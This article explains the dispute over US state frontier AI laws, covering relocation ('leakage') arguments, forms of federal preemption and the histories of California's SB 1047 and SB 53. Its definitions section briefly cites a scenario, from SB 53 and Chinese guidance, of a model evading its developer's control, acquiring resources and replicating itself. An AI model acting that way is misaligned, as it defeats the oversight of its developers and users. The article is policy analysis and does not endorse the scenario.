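# Relocation threats and federal preemption in the dispute over US state frontier AI laws

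## What state frontier AI laws, leakage and preemption are

State frontier AI laws are US state statutes that impose safety duties on companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. California enacted the first in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Opponents raise two objections. The first is that developers will leave a state that regulates them, so the state loses an industry while the dangerous work continues elsewhere. Economists call this leakage. The second is that a national industry needs a national rule and that Congress should override the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A legislator can hold either view without the other. For example, one who doubts that any company would move may still want a single rule for the whole country.

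### Frontier models and the harm legislators fear

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The models behind well-known chatbots are examples. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models of their time. Its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

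A company needs to know before it starts training whether a law will apply to it, but nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists. California's law, SB 53, instead uses the amount of computing used in training. The threshold in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the text, is more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to reach it. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a "frontier developer", and "large" ones, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, have heavier duties. A Utah bill of 2026, HB 286, used the same computing threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and so does the FRONTIER Act, the main federal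 bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough measure of its danger. Bommasani and colleagues say thresholds based on such measures are often imperfect but necessary. California's legislature conceded in its findings that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk too.

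SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same definition, so its sponsors and California's legislature agree about what they want to prevent but disagree about who should write the rule.

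*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms behind the list. A model could give a malicious person the knowledge to build a weapon of mass destruction, or it could escape its makers' control, acquire resources on its own and replicate itself. Zhang and colleagues find both scenarios in Chinese official guidance too, so lawmakers in California and New York are not alone in worrying about them.

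Bommasani and colleagues write that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, but that experts disagree on how likely this is. They want policymakers to weigh simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries alongside harms that have already occurred. California's findings are also precautionary, referring to "concern" that advanced systems "could have" such capabilities. Anyone who thinks governments should wait for observed harm will find the case for these laws weak, whatever effect the laws have on companies.

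### Why states acted before Congress

Doug Fiefia, the Republican state representative who wrote the Utah bill, said at a Washington panel in December 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety for the states.

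A state may also legislate to influence Congress. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history of how Congress has treated earlier technologies, lists several such motives. State lawmakers facing gridlock in Washington may hope to force federal action, to show that an approach works, or to have laws in place that give them more leverage when federal drafting begins. Yet Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, the activity that frontier laws regulate. Developing a model has very high up-front costs, the product is much the same for every customer, and federal agencies hold most of the expertise on weapons risks. A single state also has little reason to consider the burdens its rule places on everyone else.

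In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, and Newsom vetoed it that September. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's note, describes it as the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, and New York's RAISE Act became law. The White House released a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. On 4 June, after Illinois had passed its own frontier bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*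 (2026) covers. They introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that the bill was still under revision on 1 December, with Democratic majorities due to take over both chambers.

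### Leakage

Leakage is the part of a regulated activity that reappears outside the regulating jurisdiction instead of ending or becoming safer. As a rate:

leakage = increase in the activity elsewhere ÷ reduction in the activity at home

Suppose a state rule removes 100 units of risky training from the state, and 30 units reappear in a neighboring state because of it. Leakage is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%. The other 70 units have either stopped or continued in a safer form, so the country has 70 fewer units of risky training. At 0% leakage, none of the removed training reappears elsewhere. At 100%, the national total is unchanged, and above 100% it rises.

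The numerator is hard to get right in practice because it should include only the increase that the rule caused. If the neighbouring state would have gained 20 units anyway because land and electricity are cheaper there, only 10 of its 30 new units are leakage, and the rate is 10%. The formula also treats all units as alike. Thirty units that move to a state with no rule might be run with less care than they were at home, so the figure of 70 would overstate the safety gain.

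Activity can leak out of a state while the state's law still covers it, a distinction that matters more for AI than for, say, a cement works. Suppose the 30 units next door belong to one developer, which still sells its models to customers in the state it left. If the law applies to training within the state, the developer is free of it. If the law instead applies to offering a model to people in the state, the developer owes the same safety framework and incident reports as before. In that second case, 30 of the original 100 units have leaked by location, but all of them are still covered by the law. The state may have lost payroll and tax revenue, but the developer's duties are no lighter, so the law gave it no reason to leave.

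SB 53 looks closer to a law that applies to a product wherever its developer is based. Its definitions don't mention a location. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model anywhere, and it must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. Whether California can enforce these provisions against a company in Texas depends on the company's connection to California, such as doing business there, and on the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits state laws burdening trade between states.

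However, if a developer trained a powerful model in another state and used it only inside the company, a law based purely on sales would not apply until the model reached a customer. SB 53, by contrast, also asks large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

### Six forms of exit

Warnings that developers will "leave" a state can refer to at least six acts, and a developer can do any one of them without the others. For example, a company can keep its charter in Delaware, its engineers in San Francisco and its data centre in a third state. The table shows which acts would free a developer from a law tied to location and which would free it from a law tied to sales.

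| Form of exit | Law tied to location | Law tied to sales in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Reincorporating in another state | Escapes only if the law turns on the place of incorporation | Still applies |
| Moving headquarters | Escapes only if the law turns on the main office | Still applies |
| Moving staff | Escapes only if the law turns on where people work | Still applies |
| Training in another state | Escapes if the law turns on where training happens | Still applies once the model is on offer in the state |
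| Withholding a model from the state's customers | Still applies, because the company has not moved | Escapes for that model |
| Founding new firms elsewhere | Escapes, because the firm was never there | Applies if the firm sells in the state |

A developer can't escape a law tied to sales through any of the four kinds of relocation, from moving its charter to moving its computers. It can escape only by giving up the state's customers, which is called market withdrawal. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, raised this possibility at the panel with Fiefia. He argued that inconsistent state requirements would burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too hard. A developer that withdraws loses revenue in proportion to the size of the state's market, so the threat is more believable against a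 small state than against California.

New firms are the hardest case to observe. Companies announce headquarters moves, so those can be counted. But if a founder who would have started a company in San Francisco starts it in Austin instead, there is no move to count, and the loss appears only in a comparison of founding rates between states.

Real statutes also tie different duties to the state in different ways. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, partly through the state's labor code, and that sort of protection would more naturally depend on where employees work than on where the product is offered. A developer that moved its safety staff out of California might therefore escape that duty but remain subject to the others.

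### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme. In *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer for legislators, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) classify preemption by how Congress shows its intent to displace state law.

- Express preemption: the federal statute or regulation states in words that it displaces state law. In 1978 Congress barred states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services", an example from Fu and Phillips-Robins.
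- Field preemption: federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room left to add anything. The Supreme Court has treated nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals in this way.
- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Adkins and colleagues note that, in conflict preemption cases, the Supreme Court has found it "impossible" to comply with both state and federal law even where a company could have avoided a violation by withdrawing its product. This weakens any argument by a state that the two laws don't conflict because a company can always stop selling there.

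The types of preemption can also overlap. A state law that falls outside the wording of an express clause may still be preempted because it conflicts with federal law. Congress can guard against this with a savings clause, which limits a statute's preemptive effect, though the clause's legal force depends greatly on its wording (Duke University, 2022).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that state AI laws generally cannot be preempted without an act of Congress, and that the executive order of December 2025 does not change this. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws up to late 2026 were that order, the White House framework and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of them is a statute.

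Whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling is separate from how it shows its intent. A floor displaces weaker state rules and lets stricter ones stand. For example, employers covered by the federal wage law must pay at least the national minimum, but a state may require more. A ceiling displaces stricter rules as well. The federal rule on nutrition labels is close to a pure ceiling. In the late 1980s, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, many states were considering labeling bills, manufacturers lobbied for a single national rule, and Congress wrote a tough one that states could enforce but not change. The federal ceiling on car emissions standards has an exception. Congress overrode state standards in 1967 but let California alone seek a waiver, and the industry found that it could operate under two standards.

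The choice between a ceiling and a floor affects how much leakage can occur between states. Under a ceiling, no state may require more than federal law does on the subject, so a developer gains nothing on that subject by moving to another state. A developer can still leave a strict state for a lenient one under a floor, but it must meet the federal minimum wherever it goes in the country. It could also move abroad under either arrangement, although the FRONTIER Act would cover any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a frontier model, which again makes the duty depend on commerce rather than location.

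As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act set a ceiling by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Her November outline turned the clause into a floor. Unlike minimum wages, which differ only in amount, two safety laws can each be stricter in some respect. If one required faster incident reports and the other deeper audits, somebody would have to decide which was "more protective".

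## The case that state rules drive AI developers away

The warning that state rules would drive AI developers away became prominent in 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill that February. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that it would be the first in the country to require companies to test large AI models for safety. Whether any developer would have left California to avoid the bill depends on its requirements, which Wiener changed considerably in August.

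### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied to developers of "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that Wiener's office said such a model would be substantially more powerful than any AI that existed at the time.

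Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model before training it. Before training, the developer also had to protect the model against unauthorized access and misuse and adopt a safety and security protocol, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the developer had to publish, also before training, how it would test whether the model was likely to cause critical harm. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office listed the misuses he had in mind: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, automated crime, and the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons.

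Before releasing the model, the developer would have to take "reasonable care" to test it for such harms and reduce the risks. Gandhi cites this standard in *Setting the Record Straight*, a defense of the bill from Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored it. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to the state's attorney general.

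The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules, but accounts of the penalties differ. Brice lists penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, lists 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a developer that had spent $100 million on computing, 10% would be $10 million, or 200 times Brice's maximum for a first violation. The two scales probably apply to different violations, but they would lead to very different estimates of a developer's legal risk.

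Andreessen Horowitz wrote on 2 August, before Wiener accepted amendments in mid-August. Many of the amendments came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

| Provision | Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| False statements to the state | Criminal perjury | Civil penalty |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A board inside an existing state agency |
| Lawsuits by the attorney general | Possible for negligence without any harm | Only after harm, or under an imminent threat to public safety |
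| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuning another developer's covered model | Covered above a computing threshold, whatever the cost | Covered only from $10 million |

The opponents therefore wrote their early letters against a harsher bill than the one that reached Governor Newsom. Startup founders had argued in June that they could go to jail over misuse of their software. Wiener said even then that this was untrue, and the amendments removed the perjury clause the founders relied on. Several opponents still opposed the amended bill. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, circulated a coalition letter against it on 23 August, and NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, asked Newsom to veto it on 12 September.

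### The argument in five steps

The best-known letters came from investors, companies and members of Congress. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, released one on 21 June signed by more than 140 AI founders. *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) quotes the founders' warning that the bill could "gravely harm" California's ability to keep its AI talent. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August (OpenAI, 2024).

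Taken together, and put as strongly as possible, their argument runs like this:

1. The bill puts duties on developing a model as well as on selling it.
2. Those duties cost a developer more than California's advantages are worth.
3. Other states and countries are good substitutes for California.
4. Some developers will therefore move away, or will withhold models from Californians.
5. California loses jobs and tax revenue, while the danger from the models remains.

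### Duties on development

Andreessen Horowitz's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated developers even if they never sold or released a model. The firm argued that American technology law usually applies once a product reaches consumers, and that even strict product liability covers only companies that sell or distribute a defective product. It feared the effect on research, which US companies had been able to do largely without regulation.

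The firm also argued that every developer would have to build a shutdown capability, since nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. This is doubtful, because coverage depended on the amount of computing used in training and its cost, and a developer has to budget for both before a $100 million training run.

The timing of the duties matters to relocation because a developer can avoid a duty on in-state training, but not one on sales, by training elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz thought SB 1047 would allow this, because nothing in it required a developer to do business in California or deal with Californians. The founders seem to have read it similarly, since they wrote that companies outside California would not face the bill's thresholds and so developers might move out, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener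 replied that the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians.

Lofgren's letter covered both readings of the law. She saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or simply not release models in California, so developers would have some way to avoid the law under either reading. Incorporating elsewhere would not lose a company any customers, but withholding a model would mean giving up sales in what Gandhi points out is the world's fifth-largest economy.

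### Compliance costs

Cybersecurity measures, a written protocol, annual reviews and an outside auditor all cost money. Andreessen Horowitz added that auditors would have no agreed standards for AI safety to work from. It expected large companies to cope because they already have many lawyers, while startups would have to pay for outside counsel. In an earlier letter, dated 6 August, the venture investors' association NVCA (2024) also warned that compliance burdens small teams most and would encourage them to relocate.

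This is only a problem for startups that the bill would have covered. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and cited several that had raised more than that. But a startup that raises $100 million doesn't necessarily spend it all on one model. NVCA's own figures also suggest that few startups were near the threshold. It counted over 4,200 California AI startups that had raised a total of $159 billion since 2020, or about $38 million each for all purposes. A few large companies pull that average up, so a typical startup had raised less.

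Andreessen Horowitz answered that the threshold would soon cover many more companies. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier. However, it took the 3 × 10^25 figure from the bill's clause on fine-tuning, which applied to anyone who used that much computing to modify a model that was already covered. The threshold for an original model was 10^26. More persuasively, the firm also said that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that had used 3 × 10^25 operations for its last model would pass 10^26 in about ten months.

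Other opponents had the opposite worry. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* pointed out that computing costs fall quickly, so a competitor might train a similar model six months later and escape regulation altogether. Both effects are possible at once. If the best models keep getting more expensive while last year's capabilities get cheaper, the bill would have kept covering the leading developers and missed most of the companies behind them. That might be a flaw in a safety law, but most startups would have had no duties under the bill to avoid by relocating.

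The extra cost is harder to judge for the leading developers, because they were already doing some of what the bill required. Staff of the California Assembly called the requirements "not onerous" because the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. OpenAI told Wiener that its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration had reinforced its existing practices. SB 1047 would mostly have added legal exposure, since a company that failed to follow its own protocol could be sued. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren and NVCA (in its August letter) gave no dollar figure for these costs. They also did not estimate how much a California location is worth to a developer, so they asserted the second step of the argument without making the comparison it depends on.

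Lofgren had a better argument about startups, which concerned open-source models that anyone can download and modify. She wrote that small companies have access to advanced models because bigger companies publish them, and that the bigger companies would stop if they were liable for misuse by others. She also thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes a similar objection from the eight Democrats, who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what users do with their products.

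Gandhi replied that the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for its safety. Even if Lofgren was right about the damage, startups would have little reason to move. If Meta stopped publishing its models, a startup in Austin would lose them just as one in San Francisco would. Only the developers that publish open models could gain by moving.

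### Evidence that other places are good substitutes

Andreessen Horowitz supported its prediction by citing HP, Tesla and Apple as established technology companies that had "sought refuge" from California's perceived hostility to business. None of the three cases shows a developer leaving because of AI regulation, since all of them came more than two years before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

- HP: the company in question was Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which announced in December 2020 that it would move its headquarters to Houston. The headline that Andreessen Horowitz cites gives the reasons as saving costs and recruiting talent.
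- Tesla: Elon Musk announced in October 2021 that its headquarters would move from Palo Alto to Austin. The firm's letter contains no evidence that regulation was the cause.
- Apple: in April 2021 it announced a $1 billion campus in North Carolina for 3,000 employees. This was an expansion, and Apple's headquarters stayed in California.

The examples give the argument some support, since they show that large technology companies can work from Texas or North Carolina. But developers of frontier models may depend more than carmakers do on being near other AI researchers. OpenAI stressed in its letter that many of the industry's leading developers, entrepreneurs and researchers live and work in California. It meant to show how much the state had to lose, but this concentration also gives developers a strong reason to stay.

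Andreessen Horowitz also cited figures from CompTIA, a trade association, showing that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and that San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. The firm blamed California's reputation as a burdensome place to start and run a business. But layoffs at a few large employers or the price of housing could produce the same figures, and the firm did nothing to separate these causes.

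The figures also cover the whole technology industry, while SB 1047 concerned AI. In the same letter, Andreessen Horowitz described AI as "fueling California-based job creation at record scale". NVCA reported that more than 850 California AI startups had raised $31 billion in 2024. If California's existing rules were driving technology companies out, they were not yet driving out AI companies.

Both Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz had more relevant evidence that developers would withhold models than that they would relocate. Meta had recently decided not to release an advanced model in the European Union, a large market, because of EU rules. It did not have to leave its home state to do so.

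### What California would lose and what danger would remain

Two of the letters contain a version of the argument that doesn't depend on many companies leaving. California had a budget deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes, so NVCA warned that "even a slight migration" of AI startups could reduce the state's revenue. The R Street Institute's coalition said much the same. This is easier to believe than a prediction that the industry will leave, because a few successful startups can account for a lot of tax revenue.

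In a letter of 19 August to the speaker of the state Assembly, Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo (2024) argued that the danger would remain. If California restricted the release of open models, they wrote, developers in another state could release them, and Californians could still get them online. They concluded that the bill would do little to stop anyone from building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For a dangerous model that would otherwise have come from California, this is leakage of 100%, because the state's rule would change where the model came from without reducing the risk.

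Lofgren and Eshoo's point is strong for open models but weaker for closed ones, which a company runs on its own computers and sells access to. If such a company moves to Texas but keeps selling in California, California may still have some authority over it.

The risk of losing tax revenue and the risk of dangerous development continuing elsewhere also depend on different companies leaving. A handful of small startups could take taxable gains with them, but the bill didn't cover them, so their departure would move no frontier model beyond its reach. Dangerous development could move beyond the law's reach only if one of the few companies able to spend $100 million on training left. CCIA's coalition raised the broader concern that the bill would weaken California and help other countries dominate AI, and that those countries might not follow similar safety rules. That could happen without any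 company moving, if California's developers slowed down.

### Who predicted what

The claim that developers would leave covered several different predictions. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the boldest. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) expected most startups to relocate and called that outcome clear. Members of Congress made more cautious predictions.

| Date in 2024 | Author | Prediction | How firmly |
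|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Midha | Most startups move to other states or countries | "Will simply have to" |
| 21 June | Y Combinator's founders | California loses AI talent and its place as the location of choice | "Could" |
| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz | Developers build their products outside California | "Likely" |
| 7 August | Lofgren | Companies incorporate elsewhere or don't release models in California | "Real risk" |
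| 15 August | Eight members of Congress | The same, in nearly the same words | "Real risk" |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | Open-source development moves to another jurisdiction | "A worry" |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state | "Would" |

Brice reported that OpenAI claimed in its letter that companies would leave California. OpenAI approvingly quoted Lofgren's sentence about companies, but OpenAI itself predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to seek better opportunities elsewhere. It didn't say which of the bill's duties would make an engineer want to leave. A research engineer would not personally have to write the safety protocol or pay for the audit, so any effect would presumably come through weaker growth and slower innovation in the state, which OpenAI also warned about.

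OpenAI, which described itself as a San Francisco company, did not say that it would move. Andreessen Horowitz had investments in nearly 100 AI companies and named none that planned to leave because of the bill. Google went no further than warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). A company seriously considering a move might keep quiet to avoid alarming its staff, so this silence proves little. Still, these opponents were predicting how others would behave, and they stood to gain if legislators believed them.

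### Developers who did not oppose the amended bill

Anthropic, also based in San Francisco and a direct competitor of OpenAI, viewed the same bill differently. It had criticized an earlier version for creating complex legal obligations that could stifle innovation, and especially for letting the attorney general sue when no disaster had occurred. After Wiener adopted many of its amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not fully endorse the bill. He told Newsom that some framework of this kind was critical, whether or not it was SB 1047, and the company still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting.

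Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI and had moved Tesla's headquarters to Texas, wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill, in a post that iSideWith reproduces. His position complicates Andreessen Horowitz's use of Tesla as an example of companies leaving California. Brice also lists several AI startups among the bill's supporters.

Anthropic's judgment is the more informative of the two, because the company would have had to comply with the bill and had examined it closely enough to propose changes. However, Anthropic markets itself as a safety-focused company, so the duties may have burdened it less than other developers. Another developer might still have left, but Anthropic's position makes it hard to believe that the amended duties would have outweighed California's advantages for frontier developers in general.

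### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Opponents had by then given him many reasons besides relocation, including vague wording, the threat to open-source models and a preference for federal rules, so the veto alone is not evidence that he expected developers to leave. Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She wrote that rules on AI risk should be based on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue. She did not repeat her warning that companies would incorporate elsewhere.

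## The case that states can regulate without losing developers

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two letters disputing predictions that SB 1047 would drive developers away. In both, he argued that developers could not escape the bill by moving, and that people had wrongly predicted the same flight after earlier California laws. He sent the first, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), to the investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) on 1 July. In the second, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent to Representative Lofgren on 11 August, he also said that California had to act because Congress had not.

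### Duties that come with doing business in California

Wiener wrote that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, as the state's data privacy laws do, and he called it false that it would cover only developers located there. A San Francisco developer that moved to Austin and kept its California customers would still have to run the same safety tests. Wiener told Lofgren that applying the bill regardless of location also kept it from unfairly disadvantaging California companies.

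The courts would have to decide whether California may enforce such a duty against a company in Texas. Wiener accepted that a developer could avoid the duty by giving up its California customers, but he thought this unrealistic given the size of the state's economy. That argument would be weaker for legislators in a smaller state.

Moving would not free a developer from lawsuits either. In his July letter, Wiener pointed out that in most states, if not all, people harmed by a model can already sue its developer, whatever the model cost to train. He wrote that SB 1047 added a narrower risk, because only the attorney general could sue under it, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. That description fits the amended bill better than the July version, which let the attorney general sue before any harm occurred.

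Wiener also thought compliance would cost the large labs little, since they had already publicly committed to safety testing. The bill would stop them from dropping that commitment if their leadership changed or competition increased. A lab that would run the tests anyway could save very little by leaving, but leaving could save more for a lab that planned to cut back on testing, which is the kind a safety law most needs to reach.

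### Earlier predictions of an exodus

According to Wiener, some people insist that companies will leave whenever California regulates anything, but "it never works out that way". He gave the state's privacy law and climate rules as examples. He also recalled that some in the industry had declared San Francisco finished and Miami and Austin the new centers of technology. He wrote that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" at the technological frontier, and that San Francisco recovered while California kept regulating.

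Wiener gave no figures for any of this. California's continued lead shows that its earlier rules did not destroy the industry, but some companies may still have left, or the industry might have grown faster without the rules. Andreessen Horowitz's argument had the same weakness when it blamed regulation for California's lost technology jobs. Both sides treated the industry's overall performance as evidence of regulation's effect, although that performance also depends on many other things.

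The privacy law is Wiener's closest comparison because it also applied to companies based on their doing business in California. However, a company can usually change how it handles personal data and still sell its product. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer could have been unable to release its product at all. Experience with the privacy law is therefore better evidence about a law that mostly requires disclosure, such as SB 53, than about SB 1047.

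### Acting because Congress has not

Lofgren wanted the federal government to handle AI risk. Wiener replied that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress "has not passed major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks". He wrote that Congress had passed no law on data privacy or net neutrality, while California had legislated on both. He thought AI was advancing too quickly, and the stakes for public safety were too high, for the state to wait.

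Governor Newsom accepted much of this when he vetoed SB 1047. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces his veto message. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially without federal action, but that it had to be based on empirical evidence and science. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, which might give the public false confidence, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of those models.

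Congress had still passed no frontier AI law by December 2026. At the Washington panel that Keith covered, Utah representative Doug Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one within twelve months. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect one to become law within a year. Wiener's description of Congress has therefore been accurate for more than two years. It explains why a state might want to legislate, but a state that does so could still lose companies.

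### States as laboratories

Fiefia also argued at the panel that states should go first because they are "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. His own bill would require AI companies to publish their safety plans and disclose incidents, and it would protect whistleblowers. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. He said "three years is a lifetime in AI" and opposed a three-year federal block on state rules because it could keep states from responding to new risks.

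Researchers can compare road deaths in two states with different speed limits, but they can't evaluate frontier AI rules the same way, because a frontier developer sells the same model in every state. If an Illinois law makes that developer more careful, Californians benefit too, and a comparison between the two states would show no difference.

States can still test whether a rule is practical by finding out whether companies file useful incident reports, whether enough competent auditors exist, and what compliance costs. Some of this evidence is due soon. The California Legislature's enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized incident information every year from January 2027. New York's office must begin a year later.

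Federal drafters have already used similar language in the FRONTIER Act, which fits Fiefia's account. However, the computing threshold that the act shares with SB 53, 10^26 operations, did not originate in a state. Wiener noted in July 2024 that President Biden's executive order on AI already used it.

### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047 and what it dropped

The committee's staff called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 1047 would have required developers to take particular precautions. SB 53 mainly requires them to explain what precautions they take, and then holds the large ones to their explanations. Wiener dropped these parts of the earlier bill:

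- the ability to shut a model down, and the other duties that applied before training;
- the prohibition on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- the yearly outside audit;
- checks by operators of large computing clusters on whether a customer meant to train a covered model;
- the state board that would have overseen the law;
- fines in proportion to the cost of a model's training.

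The staff analysis also explains why accounts of SB 1047's penalties differed so much. The fines of 10% and 30% of computing costs were for developers, while the fines starting at $50,000 and $100,000 were for operators of computing clusters.

SB 53 kept protections for employees who report dangers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework on ten subjects. They must describe, for example, how they decide that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what they do then, and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The statute sets no safety threshold, so each developer chooses and publishes its own, and risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its framework.

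SB 53 places much lighter duties on frontier developers with $500 million or less in yearly revenue. They must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A startup that managed to train a frontier model would therefore gain almost nothing by leaving California to avoid the law.

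California's legislature weakened the bill further before passing it. It raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed audits that would have begun in 2030. It also narrowed the incidents that developers must report, including the theft of a model's weights, which they now have to report only if it results in death or injury. According to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

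Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two business groups, opposed it, while CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8.

Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but he later signed SB 53, which still covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The two bills differ far more in the duties they impose than in the models they cover. SB 53 addresses his criticism partly by requiring the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

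### New York's two versions

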